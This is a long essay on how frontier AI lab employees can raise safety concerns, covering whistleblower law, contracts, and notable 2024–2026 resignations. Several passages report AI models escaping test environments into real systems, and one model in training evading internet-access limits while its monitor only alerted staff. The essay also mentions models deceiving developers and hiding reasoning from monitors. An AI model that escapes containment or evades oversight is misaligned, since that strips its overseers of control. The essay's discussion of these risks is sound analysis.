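For most employees, a joint letter with a personal comment is the best first step. It carries little risk, and a junior researcher's own post would probably go unnoticed. Someone in Hubinger's position can do more with a separate statement, since few people can describe the state of a company's safety work with the same authority. A joint letter may leave out some of what such a person thinks, because it contains only what a thousand people could agree on.

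Researchers who decide to speak alone should check the company's rules and tell their manager before publishing. They should stick to non-confidential knowledge from their own work, say what they would prefer the industry to do, and explain why they are staying. The former OpenAI researcher in the 2025 thread also suggested looking for things to say that the company couldn't fire you for without looking plainly unjust. A calm statement that you would support a pause binding every company, including your own, easily meets that standard, unlike a post mocking colleagues by name.

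## Reporting danger outside the company

Hubinger and Marks criticised Anthropic in public without revealing secrets. Other employees may know something their company hasn't disclosed, such as a failed safety test that managers ignored. Their contracts usually forbid them to reveal it. They are whistleblowing if they go outside the normal chain of command and tell someone with the power to act.

### When disclosure is justified

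Richard De George, a philosopher of business ethics, published the best-known criteria in 1981. He was writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could burst and catch fire in a rear-end collision. He argued that engineers may go public if the product will do serious harm, they have told their superior, and they have then tried every other route inside the company, up to the board. They have a duty to go public only if they also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that speaking out will bring about the necessary change and is worth the personal risk.

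A researcher with weak evidence may therefore be free to speak without being obliged to. But all of De George's conditions are harder to apply to AI than to a car.

The requirement of serious harm has to include a serious risk of harm, or it would rule out warnings about the worst dangers. Ford could crash Pintos and see how often they caught fire, but nobody can test for human extinction that way, so an AI researcher usually has only a probability to report. If a model has a 2% chance of killing a million people, it will most likely kill nobody, but the expected toll is 20,000 deaths.

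Trying internal channels makes most sense when senior managers don't know about a danger. A worried researcher at Anthropic could go to Dario Amodei and find that he is worried too. The general danger is already public knowledge, so a whistleblower has to report something more specific, such as a concealed accident or a safety promise that the company has broken. Internal channels can also be too slow, for example when an inquiry takes three months and the model comes out in three weeks.

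The evidence is hard for outsiders to interpret. A record of a model hiding its reasoning from its monitors might frighten an alignment researcher but mean nothing to a prosecutor, who could easily find another expert to call it a quirk of the test. Going public is also unlikely to work, because Congress hasn't given any agency the power to stop a dangerous model. So AI researchers will rarely have a duty to go public by De George's standard. That seems too lenient when the harm could be enormous, since even a small chance of preventing it could justify sacrificing a career.

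The danger may also be lawful. The Pinto, for example, met the federal safety standards in force when Ford designed it. De George didn't require anyone to have broken the law, but most whistleblower statutes do.

### The contracts

In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement that barred them from criticising the company for life. The agreement also barred them from disclosing that it existed, and anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused. He risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

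Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take the equity back. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their equity, and Kokotajlo kept his. That week it also released most former employees from their promises.

At the end of June, Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had also asked people to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied a few days later that the company had never tied such agreements to equity, but had routinely put them in severance deals and some contracts outside the United States. He said the company had begun removing them that month, people who had already signed were free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the agreements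 against anyone who raised safety concerns.

Secret agreements not to criticize a company do harm even if the company never sues. Suppose 40 people leave, ten of them think the company is reckless, and six of those would normally say so. If five of the six stay quiet because of the agreement, outsiders hear one critic and assume the other 39 were content. Employees still there assume the same and keep their own doubts to themselves.

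People also censor themselves when no contract requires it. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denies discriminating. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, almost nobody could prove that the firing was retaliation, and her colleagues will have noticed. Even if OpenAI is telling the truth, employees with safety complaints now have a reason to hesitate before raising them.

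### The right to warn

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. They asked frontier companies for four things and have got some of them.

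| Request | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No contracts that forbid criticism about risks, and no taking away earned pay as punishment | OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew theirs; California bans contracts that block certain reports to officials |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | California requires the largest developers to have an anonymous internal channel, but not one that leads to an independent body |
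| A culture in which staff can raise risks openly if they protect trade secrets | Uneven: more than a thousand people signed the July 2026 letter, but many still talk to reporters only anonymously |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | Neither California's law nor the proposed federal one protects this; the EU's rules come closest |

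The signatories' last request is meant for employees who have no other way left to report a danger. It is the hardest request for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other ways have failed.

### What California protects

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. In June 2025, a group of academics advising the state's governor published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). They didn't endorse any bill, but they suggested that lawmakers consider protecting whistleblowers who report more than illegal conduct, since a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking the law. They also raised the question of whether to cover contractors, which would make companies more accountable but cost more to administer. Whatever the rules covered, they wanted whistleblowers to have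 a clear and safe procedure for reporting.

The legislature took only part of this advice. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 itself, but it protects only "covered employees" who report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator who tests models for dangerous abilities almost certainly qualifies, but a pretraining engineer who notices the same danger probably doesn't, and it is unclear whether an interpretability researcher does. Early drafts also covered contractors, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Since the law applies only to employment contracts under Californian law,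 it probably also leaves out Google DeepMind's researchers in London.

A danger that breaks no law must meet a high threshold. The risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But the definition of a critical safety incident comes close to what many safety researchers fear. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, it includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

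Covered employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem, according to the law's text on FindLaw. The list doesn't include journalists. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who made the report every month and give their officers and directors a summary every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). This makes it harder for a manager to suppress a complaint, though a director might still not read about a danger until after the model's release.

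An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the company broke the law, the company has to prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for what it did, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. That would help someone whose employer gives an unrelated excuse for firing them.

SB 53 also partly closes the gap that Bommasani and colleagues noticed. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, and California can fine them up to $1 million for breaking it. An employee who reports that the company is ignoring its framework may therefore be reporting a violation of the law, which any employee can do. But the frameworks are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from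 industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. The median for governance, which includes audits, board oversight and whether the company's culture lets people raise risks, was 20%. A company that copied the best practice of each rival would score 75% for governance. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit.

These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company with a poor score may still treat internal critics well. But it's hard to catch a company breaking a vague promise. If a framework says the company "may consider" a pause, an employee can't report the company for failing to pause.

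### Other states and the European Union

Other American states are adding protections. Illinois has passed a law that will protect employees who raise AI safety concerns from 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Connecticut has adopted a narrower law on internal reporting and whistleblowers. In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, as Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* describes. New York's general whistleblower law is also unusual because it can protect workers even when no law has been broken.

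The European Union's rules cover more people. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects employees, contractors and former staff who learn through work of breaches of certain EU laws and report them. From 2 August 2026, the AI Act is due to extend this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Bommasani and colleagues note that the Act also gives people a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks whether products are safe. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

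A whistleblower in the EU is protected only if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They can go straight to the authorities without telling the company. They also stay protected if they go to the press after the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or when the public is in imminent danger.

The directive doesn't cover dangers that break no law, but this matters less than it would in the United States. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, so ignoring one may be illegal. The directive's main weakness is that national courts in Europe enforce it, and they could do little for an engineer whom OpenAI had fired in San Francisco.

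### The federal bill

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Sayidali and colleagues give the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's models as an example. If an employee had foreseen the escape and warned a government body, it is unclear whether any law would have protected them.

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would probably have covered that employee. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced model, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that they were right. The bill covers reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress,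 or people inside the company with the authority to act, but not to the press.

Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department hadn't decided it within 180 days. If they won, they would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration. If the bill had been law in 2024, OpenAI could not have used its exit agreement to punish a former employee for warning Congress.

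The bill still isn't law. Grassley tried to pass it in late September by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. But a vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed in July, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported in November that the Senate was still at an impasse.

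If Congress doesn't pass the protections before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to start again. The protections have backers in both parties, so the Democratic majorities arriving that month needn't hurt their chances. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's authors is reworking it to override only weaker state laws. Anthropic's draft federal bill would also protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

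Until one of these bills passes, securities law may protect some employees whom AI law leaves out. A company can break securities law by misleading investors about a danger, even if the danger itself is legal. Anthropic has been a public company since November, so an employee who reasonably believes that it misled shareholders about its safety work can report that to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects whistleblowers and sometimes pays them. The protection covers reporting the false statement rather than the danger itself, but the report may still bring the danger to an investigator's attention.

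### Joining in order to sound the alarm

Some people want to work at a frontier company so they can warn the world if the company is about to do something terrible. Critics who tell everyone to turn these jobs down accept that someone should be in a position to give that warning, but doubt that a new recruit would be much use.

The critics expect companies to keep the most sensitive information among senior staff, and to restrict it further as the stakes rise. Several current employees say in private that they would blow the whistle, and a newcomer is unlikely to see more than they do. The critics also think an employee can blow the whistle only once. Even if the law prevents a dismissal, managers can move the person away from sensitive work, so would-be whistleblowers keep holding back and may wait too long. Finally, there may never be an obvious moment to act. Safety researchers already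 see plenty of evidence that the companies are reckless, but it hasn't persuaded most outsiders, and nobody knows what would.

A report can be useful without being a one-time warning about the end of the world. A regulator who can't judge whether a model is deceptive can still judge whether the company ran a test it had promised to run. Employees don't always need seniority to learn such facts, because the people who run the tests are often the first to know. A confidential report to an attorney general need not end an employee's access to information inside the company, so the same person can report again later. Employees can also write down in advance what they would report, such as a false statement to a regulator or a release after a failed test, so that they don't have to recognise a turning point when it comes.

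The chance of witnessing hidden danger is a good reason for people who already work at these companies to be ready to report it, but a weak reason to join. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company will hide something important during a newcomer's three years there. The newcomer has a 25% chance of seeing it and, if they do, a 50% chance of reporting it in time. The report then has a 20% chance of changing what happens. Overall, the newcomer has a one in 200 chance of changing the outcome. If ten colleagues are each independently just as likely to see and report it, there is only about a 26% chance that none of them does, so the newcomer's chance of making the difference falls to about one in 760. These numbers are invented, and a second witness can make the first more believable. Even so, such a small chance is not enough to justify taking a job that does harm every day.

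A milder plan is to take the job and quietly tell outside allies about important developments. None of the laws described here protects an employee who does this. It would usually break the employee's contract, and if the company found out, other safety researchers could lose their access too.

### Which channel to try first

A researcher who has found something alarming should talk to an employment lawyer before anyone else, preferably one who has represented whistleblowers. The conversation is confidential and has little downside apart from the lawyer's fee. The lawyer can say whether whistleblower law covers the researcher and which documents are safe to keep. Federal law lets people give trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or a government official to report a suspected violation of law, but a danger that breaks no law may fall outside that exception. Copying files before getting advice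 is therefore a serious risk. Dated notes about what happened and who knew are usually safer than copied files, provided the notes contain no confidential material and the lawyer agrees.

The next step is normally to tell a manager in writing. The manager may know something that explains the problem, and if not, the researcher has a record of having raised it. The researcher may then be left out of meetings or moved to another project, and it is hard to prove that this is retaliation. If the manager is the problem or does nothing, the researcher can use the company's anonymous channel and ask for the report to go to the board. The report may not stay anonymous if it describes, for example, a test result that only three people saw.

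The researcher can then go to the authorities. In California these are the attorney general or a federal agency, and in the EU they are the AI Office or a national regulator. If investors have been misled, the researcher can go to the SEC. An official can keep the researcher's name confidential and demand documents that the researcher couldn't safely take. The company may still guess who made the report, and the researcher has little protection if the report falls outside the statute. The researcher can also approach members of Congress, who may be more interested from January, since Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Until Grassley's bill passes, a researcher who approaches them should ask the lawyer what protection applies.

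The press is a last resort for most people. Publicity can force a company to act within days, as it did with OpenAI's exit agreements, but in the United States a researcher who gives confidential information to a reporter risks dismissal and a lawsuit. Publishing the details can also be dangerous, for example if they explain how to get round a model's safeguards against helping to make weapons. A researcher who goes to the press should describe the failure without giving instructions for exploiting it.

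The order can change in an emergency. If a release is three weeks away and the researcher believes it could kill people, they should tell the board and the authorities on the same day rather than wait for the first monthly update from an internal inquiry.

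## Leaving, and what to say on leaving

A researcher who has objected inside the company, spoken in public and perhaps gone to a regulator, all without result, can still resign. Many people who resign take better work elsewhere and say little about why. Others publish their criticism when they leave. A researcher can also threaten to leave unless something changes, which may bring about the change without anyone losing a job.

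### Quiet exits

Buck Shlegeris has talked to many people who left leading AI companies partly because they thought their employer was too careless. In the discussion under *Ten people on the inside*, he wrote that most of them have never directly criticised the company since. They mainly left because they found working there very unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere. He usually advises such people to stay if the company has very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. He doesn't extend this advice to Anthropic, where he thinks one more safety researcher matters less.

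Readers disagreed about how many of the people who left OpenAI in 2024 did so in protest. One thought that only one or two safety researchers had ever quit a leading company over its safety policies. Another counted about six who had called OpenAI reckless when they announced their departures, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Steven Adler and Miles Brundage. The first reader replied that Brundage hadn't given safety policies as a reason. Brundage could reasonably be counted either way, because he had written that no frontier company was ready for human-level general AI and had complained about limits on what he could publish.

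A former OpenAI employee in the same discussion said they had left partly because they thought the company's leaders were untrustworthy, but that its safety policies had played no significant part. They found it hard to know which policies were right, and thought many of the ones safety researchers had pushed for, including some they had pushed for themselves, were mostly for show.

Another reader warned that people who leave for other reasons, such as poor performance, may also mention safety because it sounds better. Outsiders can't check motives, but they can read what people published, and a fair count on that basis is about six, far fewer than the number who left worried.

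Researchers who leave can decide after their last day whether to speak publicly. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. He later wrote on X that companies are racing to build machines much smarter than any human and that "we may not survive this", according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

### Leike and Kokotajlo

Jan Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment and led its superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that OpenAI's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his criticism the same day. By resigning, he gave up leading the industry's best-known alignment team and any hope of getting it the computing power OpenAI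 had promised.

OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team, which had only about 20 members, and Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to work on the same problem. By late August, Fortune (2024) had listed eight more departures from OpenAI's safety research, including co-founder John Schulman's.

Kokotajlo had quit in April because he no longer believed OpenAI would behave responsibly when it got close to building human-level general AI. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit contract and so risked losing shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth, though he kept them in the end. He then started a group that writes detailed forecasts of how AI might develop.

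Kokotajlo was much more junior than Leike, but his exit had a clearer effect. He could point to a particular contract, any reader could see what was wrong with it, and OpenAI could fix it in a week at little expense. Leike wanted the company to change its priorities, which would have required it to give up far more.

Kokotajlo's departure also made an impression on Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher at OpenAI. Coxon told reporters he took note when safety staff left, but assumed governments would slow things down if they ever had to. He stayed in pretraining for about two more years, even though a friend tried to convince him that the work was dangerous.

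### February 2026

Mrinank Sharma led the safeguards research team at Anthropic. On 9 February 2026 he published a letter he had sent to his team, saying that the "world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was one. He was proud of his work on why models flatter their users and on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes his complaint that the team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most". He planned to study poetry and, Tech Brew (2026) reported, to become "invisible".

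Sharma didn't say who applied the pressure or what anyone had set aside. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mocked the letter for this. Even a reader who trusted him completely wouldn't have known what to ask Anthropic to change, and the company had no specific claim to answer.

Two days later, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in an essay in The New York Times. She objected specifically to OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that advertising based on this information could manipulate users in ways nobody yet understands. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig expected the company to gradually weaken those promises because it needed revenue, and she compared it to Facebook.

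Outsiders can test her charge, which wasn't about catastrophe, by watching whether OpenAI keeps its promises. She made it during a quarrel between OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had just mocked ChatGPT's advertisements in a Super Bowl commercial, and Sam Altman had called the commercial deceptive, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. Readers could therefore easily take her essay as support for Anthropic, though she had written about her own employer.

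### Coxon and Robinson

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He accused both of his former employers of racing to build superintelligence that improves itself, and called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should launch. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down, but less hopeful about preventing a global race. He thought preventing one might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* gives nearly the whole text of his announcement, which he ended by asking other researchers whether they should keep their heads down or call for different conditions.

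The next day he spoke to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He had left with no Anthropic shares, because he had been there for four months and employees have to stay for six before they own any, but he still had shares in OpenAI. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he was worried about what would come next, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He thought excessive fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes helped colleagues justify pressing on.

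When Coxon wrote "Neither company is acting responsibly," he meant that the race itself is irresponsible, however carefully Anthropic runs it. Many readers of the original post would have understood a broader charge, because the sentence can easily suggest that he had watched people break rules. He also rejects the word "whistleblower" because he revealed no secrets. He would have been harder to attack if he had explained this in the post.

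David Robinson left OpenAI about three weeks later and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. In three and a half years there, he had helped write the company's framework for managing severe risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing a system and then strengthening its safeguards when something goes wrong. He argued that this guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures get worse as the models get stronger.

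Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, an Israeli news report, describes the examples Robinson gave. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company improved its security. Then a model in training got round the limits on its internet access. A monitor that should have shut the model off automatically only alerted staff. Robinson added that Anthropic had also switched off some of its own safeguards by mistake. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him calling for AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, and for nobody to build much more capable systems until there is a science of whether models behave well when unobserved.

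OpenAI had already disclosed the incidents. Robinson, who had written the company's safety reports, added his judgement that the incidents came from its culture and would keep happening. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, and it had shelved a model days earlier. The researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) called Robinson one of the most pragmatic people he knows, and thought the fact that Robinson had given up on change from inside was itself a reason to act. Few readers know Robinson that well, and he admitted in the essay that publicly resigning from OpenAI had become something of a cliché.

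| Who left, and from what post | Stated reason | How specific | Money given up | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma, head of safeguards research at Anthropic | Many crises at once, and pressure to compromise on values | Low | None reported | Wide coverage, some of it mocking |
| Hitzig, research scientist at OpenAI | Advertisements in ChatGPT | High: one decision | None reported | Coverage alongside a quarrel between the two companies |
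| Coxon, pretraining researcher who had just moved to safety at Anthropic | The race to superintelligence | Clear about the race, but alleged no particular misconduct | All his Anthropic shares; he kept those in OpenAI | More than 115 million views in about a day, and replies from company heads |
| Robinson, head of safety reports at OpenAI | A culture of fixing problems after they happen | High: named failures and remedies | None reported | A defence from OpenAI and attention in the press |

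The most specific statements didn't get the most attention. Many more people heard Coxon than Robinson, although Coxon gave less detail and had almost no public profile.

### What Coxon's post changed

Within days of the post, the heads of rival companies publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Altman said it would be unwise for OpenAI to go public in 2026, mainly because of growing concern about safety. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* credits Coxon, half seriously, with postponing a share sale that would have valued the company at more than a trillion dollars.

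The same article raises the possibility that OpenAI had planned the delay anyway, and it probably had. The morning after Coxon's post, too soon for his warning to have had much effect on anyone's plans, Nolan reported that OpenAI's timetable had already slipped towards 2027.

The calls for a slowdown also had earlier causes. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Both companies paused some tests. More than a thousand employees, including Amodei, had signed the July letter. By the time Coxon resigned, Anthropic had also promised to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a coordinated slowdown two days before the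 post, according to the Polish news report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* from RMF24. On the day of the post, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

Comparing Coxon with Sharma helps separate these causes. Sharma held a more senior safety post at the same company, and his resignation in February made news worldwide, but no chief executive called for a slowdown because of it. Coxon wrote a clearer statement, and two senior colleagues at Anthropic publicly backed him. But the biggest difference is probably that AI systems had broken into other companies' computers in the meantime. The incidents and the letter explain why company leaders were ready to call for a slowdown, while Coxon's post better explains why several did so in the same week and why people outside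 the industry were listening.

Governments moved much less. President Trump said that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail America needed, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as fearmongering. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Some opponents of regulation decided that the resignation was part of a coordinated plot to win rules that favour the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided alone and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Some of those people promoted his post, which gave the accusers something to cite.

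He has since become less sure about leaving. In a later conversation at Stanford, reported in NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, he said he wasn't convinced that leaving had more impact than staying to do safety research would have, and that he might go back. He also said that the companies say they support slowing down but don't act on it, and if he is right, the most visible result of his resignation was a set of speeches.

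### What the company loses

A researcher who leaves can no longer test unreleased models or speak up in the meeting before a launch. Their knowledge of the company also goes out of date within months.

A safety researcher who leaves may be replaced by someone who cares less about the work. An experienced employee is also harder to replace than a new recruit, because they know the software and have earned people's trust. If Robinson's successor is less willing to put embarrassing results in a safety report, the public will know less about the next model and may never find out why. So there is often a stronger case for staying in a useful safety job than there was for taking it.

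A pretraining researcher is in the opposite position, because the skills that make them hard to replace also speed up the work they fear. But Coxon had just moved from pretraining to safety research at Anthropic, so his resignation took a researcher away from safety rather than pretraining.

Exits can also make the remaining staff less cautious as a group. Suppose nine people advise on whether to delay a launch, and five of them favour delay. If one of the five resigns in protest and the company hires somebody less worried, the majority is now against delay. The four who remain then have less reason to stay, and if they leave too, nobody is left to argue for delay. Hirschman noticed this pattern in the Nigerian railways, whose most demanding customers left first.

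OpenAI is the obvious place to look for this effect. It lost much of its safety leadership in 2024, and Mint reports that by October 2026 it had lost another safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, and dismissed three researchers for breaking rules on sensitive information. Robinson was there throughout and concluded that the company wasn't being careful enough. But hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the July letter, and in September its safety staff got a model shelved. New people can become worried, especially after an accident. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if Leike and his colleagues had stayed, so the argument is plausible but unproven.

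When a worried researcher leaves, the company also has one fewer person concerned about the risks. Leike went to Anthropic, Benton to METR and Kokotajlo to his forecasting group, where they could keep working on the problem. The loss is greatest when the researcher leaves a company with few other worried people and then stops working on AI safety altogether.

### What the cost of leaving proves

Giving up money makes a warning easier to believe, because few people would do it for a claim they thought was false. Kokotajlo is the best example. He ended up keeping his shares, but he didn't know he would when he refused to sign.

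Coxon's sacrifice was real but smaller than some headlines suggested. He gave up shares he would have owned two months later, but kept those he had earned at OpenAI. At Stanford, the political scientist Robert Reich asked whether this hurt his credibility. Coxon said he liked money and agreed that it was "blood money". He added he would donate it if he thought that would change anything.

His answer was embarrassing, but the shares don't give him an obvious motive to exaggerate the danger. He calls for a slowdown, which would probably make them worth less unless it protected OpenAI from smaller rivals. People who suspect a plot believe that is the kind of slowdown he wants. Selling the shares would settle the question more simply than arguing about it.

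A costly resignation shows that someone is sincere, but they can still be wrong. Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he is afraid, but little evidence about whether AI will kill anyone by 2030. Robinson's account of a monitor that failed is more useful for judging that risk, even though he isn't known to have given up any money to publish it. Leaving can also bring fame and job offers, so a person who resigns may give up less than it seems.

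### Threatening to leave

The strongest example of a resignation threat restored Altman at OpenAI in November 2023, but it had nothing to do with making AI safer. Nearly the whole staff joined it, and Altman was back within five days, after pressure from employees and investors (Fortune, 2025). The staff had a single demand that the board could grant immediately, and Microsoft had offered them jobs, so the threat was easy to believe.

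A lone safety researcher has much less leverage. Suppose a month's delay to a launch would cost a company $500 million, and losing a researcher costs it $10 million in hiring and unfinished work. Managers who care only about money would let one researcher leave, or even 40, rather than delay the launch, but they would give in if more than 50 were ready to leave. If the lone researcher only wants the company to publish an embarrassing test result, which would cost it $5 million, one credible threat to leave is enough. Anyone thinking of making such a threat should compare what their departure would cost the company with what the request would cost it before choosing what to ask for.

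Coxon thinks the companies talk about slowing down to prevent a mass exodus. If so, they already worry about employees leaving and have found that speeches are the easiest way to keep them. Employees should therefore ask for a commitment with a deadline, which an outsider can verify. After the failure Robinson described, they could have asked for a monitor that automatically shuts a model off, to be working before the next training run and tested by an independent evaluator.

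People may hesitate to join a group threat to resign in case nobody else does. To avoid that risk, they can sign a pledge that takes effect only when 50 people have signed, and leave the list with a lawyer until then. Nobody should sign as a bluff, because if a researcher threatens to resign and then stays, managers will take their next objection less seriously, and the researcher may lose access to sensitive work in the meantime.

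### Fixing the conditions beforehand

Deciding when to leave is easier before there is a launch to argue about and shares are about to vest. A researcher who writes down reasons for leaving, as Carlsmith's example suggests, should choose events that a friend could recognise from the outside, and decide in advance what to do about each one.

If the researcher has spent most of the past six months on product work, or the company has blocked a paper that other safety teams need, leaving quietly for a better job is usually enough. If managers could fix a dangerous fault but haven't, threatening to resign is better, preferably together with colleagues. If the company releases a model that failed one of the company's own compulsory safety tests, or refuses to join a slowdown that its rivals have verifiably accepted, the public has a reason to know. The researcher should then expect to leave and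 say why, after a lawyer has checked what they are free to disclose.

The list should also include reasons to stay. Shlegeris advises that someone who is one of very few worried people at a careless company should set a higher bar for leaving than someone at Anthropic. They should also ask whether another worried person could take over their work, and try to find a replacement before resigning.

The leaving statement is also worth drafting early. It should describe the job, what the writer saw there and what they didn't see, so that nobody mistakes a fear about the future for an accusation of misconduct. It should ask for a particular change, as Robinson's essay did, and disclose any shares the writer still holds and anyone who helped with publicity. It can be generous to colleagues. Caitlin Kalinowski, who resigned from OpenAI in 2026 over its deal with the Pentagon, wrote that she had deep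 respect for Altman and the team, Gizmodo reported. Former colleagues are more likely to listen to someone who writes like that, and the writer may one day want to go back.

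## How people outside should treat those inside

Safety researchers outside the frontier companies can cooperate with people inside, criticise them while staying on speaking terms, or shun them by refusing to socialise with them, hire them or invite them to events. For most of the field's history they have cooperated.

### The case for friendly relations

In his August 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as two halves of one community, going to the same parties. He thought AI safety worked like this and saw good reasons to keep it that way. AI companies paid for safety teams that did good work and gave them the latest models. Most other AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety, but might come to see its supporters the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.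 The companies were also willing to discuss stopgap measures, such as a shared policy on publishing dangerous results.

Alexander also worried that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most damage to those capable of feeling shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought that if their staff quit, companies that cared less about safety would take the lead in AI. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. He had made up the dates, and admitted that a 30-year delay might be worth having even if Facebook got there first.

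AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander, adds that both groups hope for a technological utopia and think AI is the best tool for building it. A capabilities researcher who becomes frightened can therefore keep the hopes that brought them into the field, and only has to accept that the utopia would come later. That should make changing sides easier than it would be for an oil executive, especially if the researcher already has friends on the other side. But friendly persuasion can be slow. Jacob Coxon stayed in pretraining for about two years despite a friend's warnings.

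### The case for stigma

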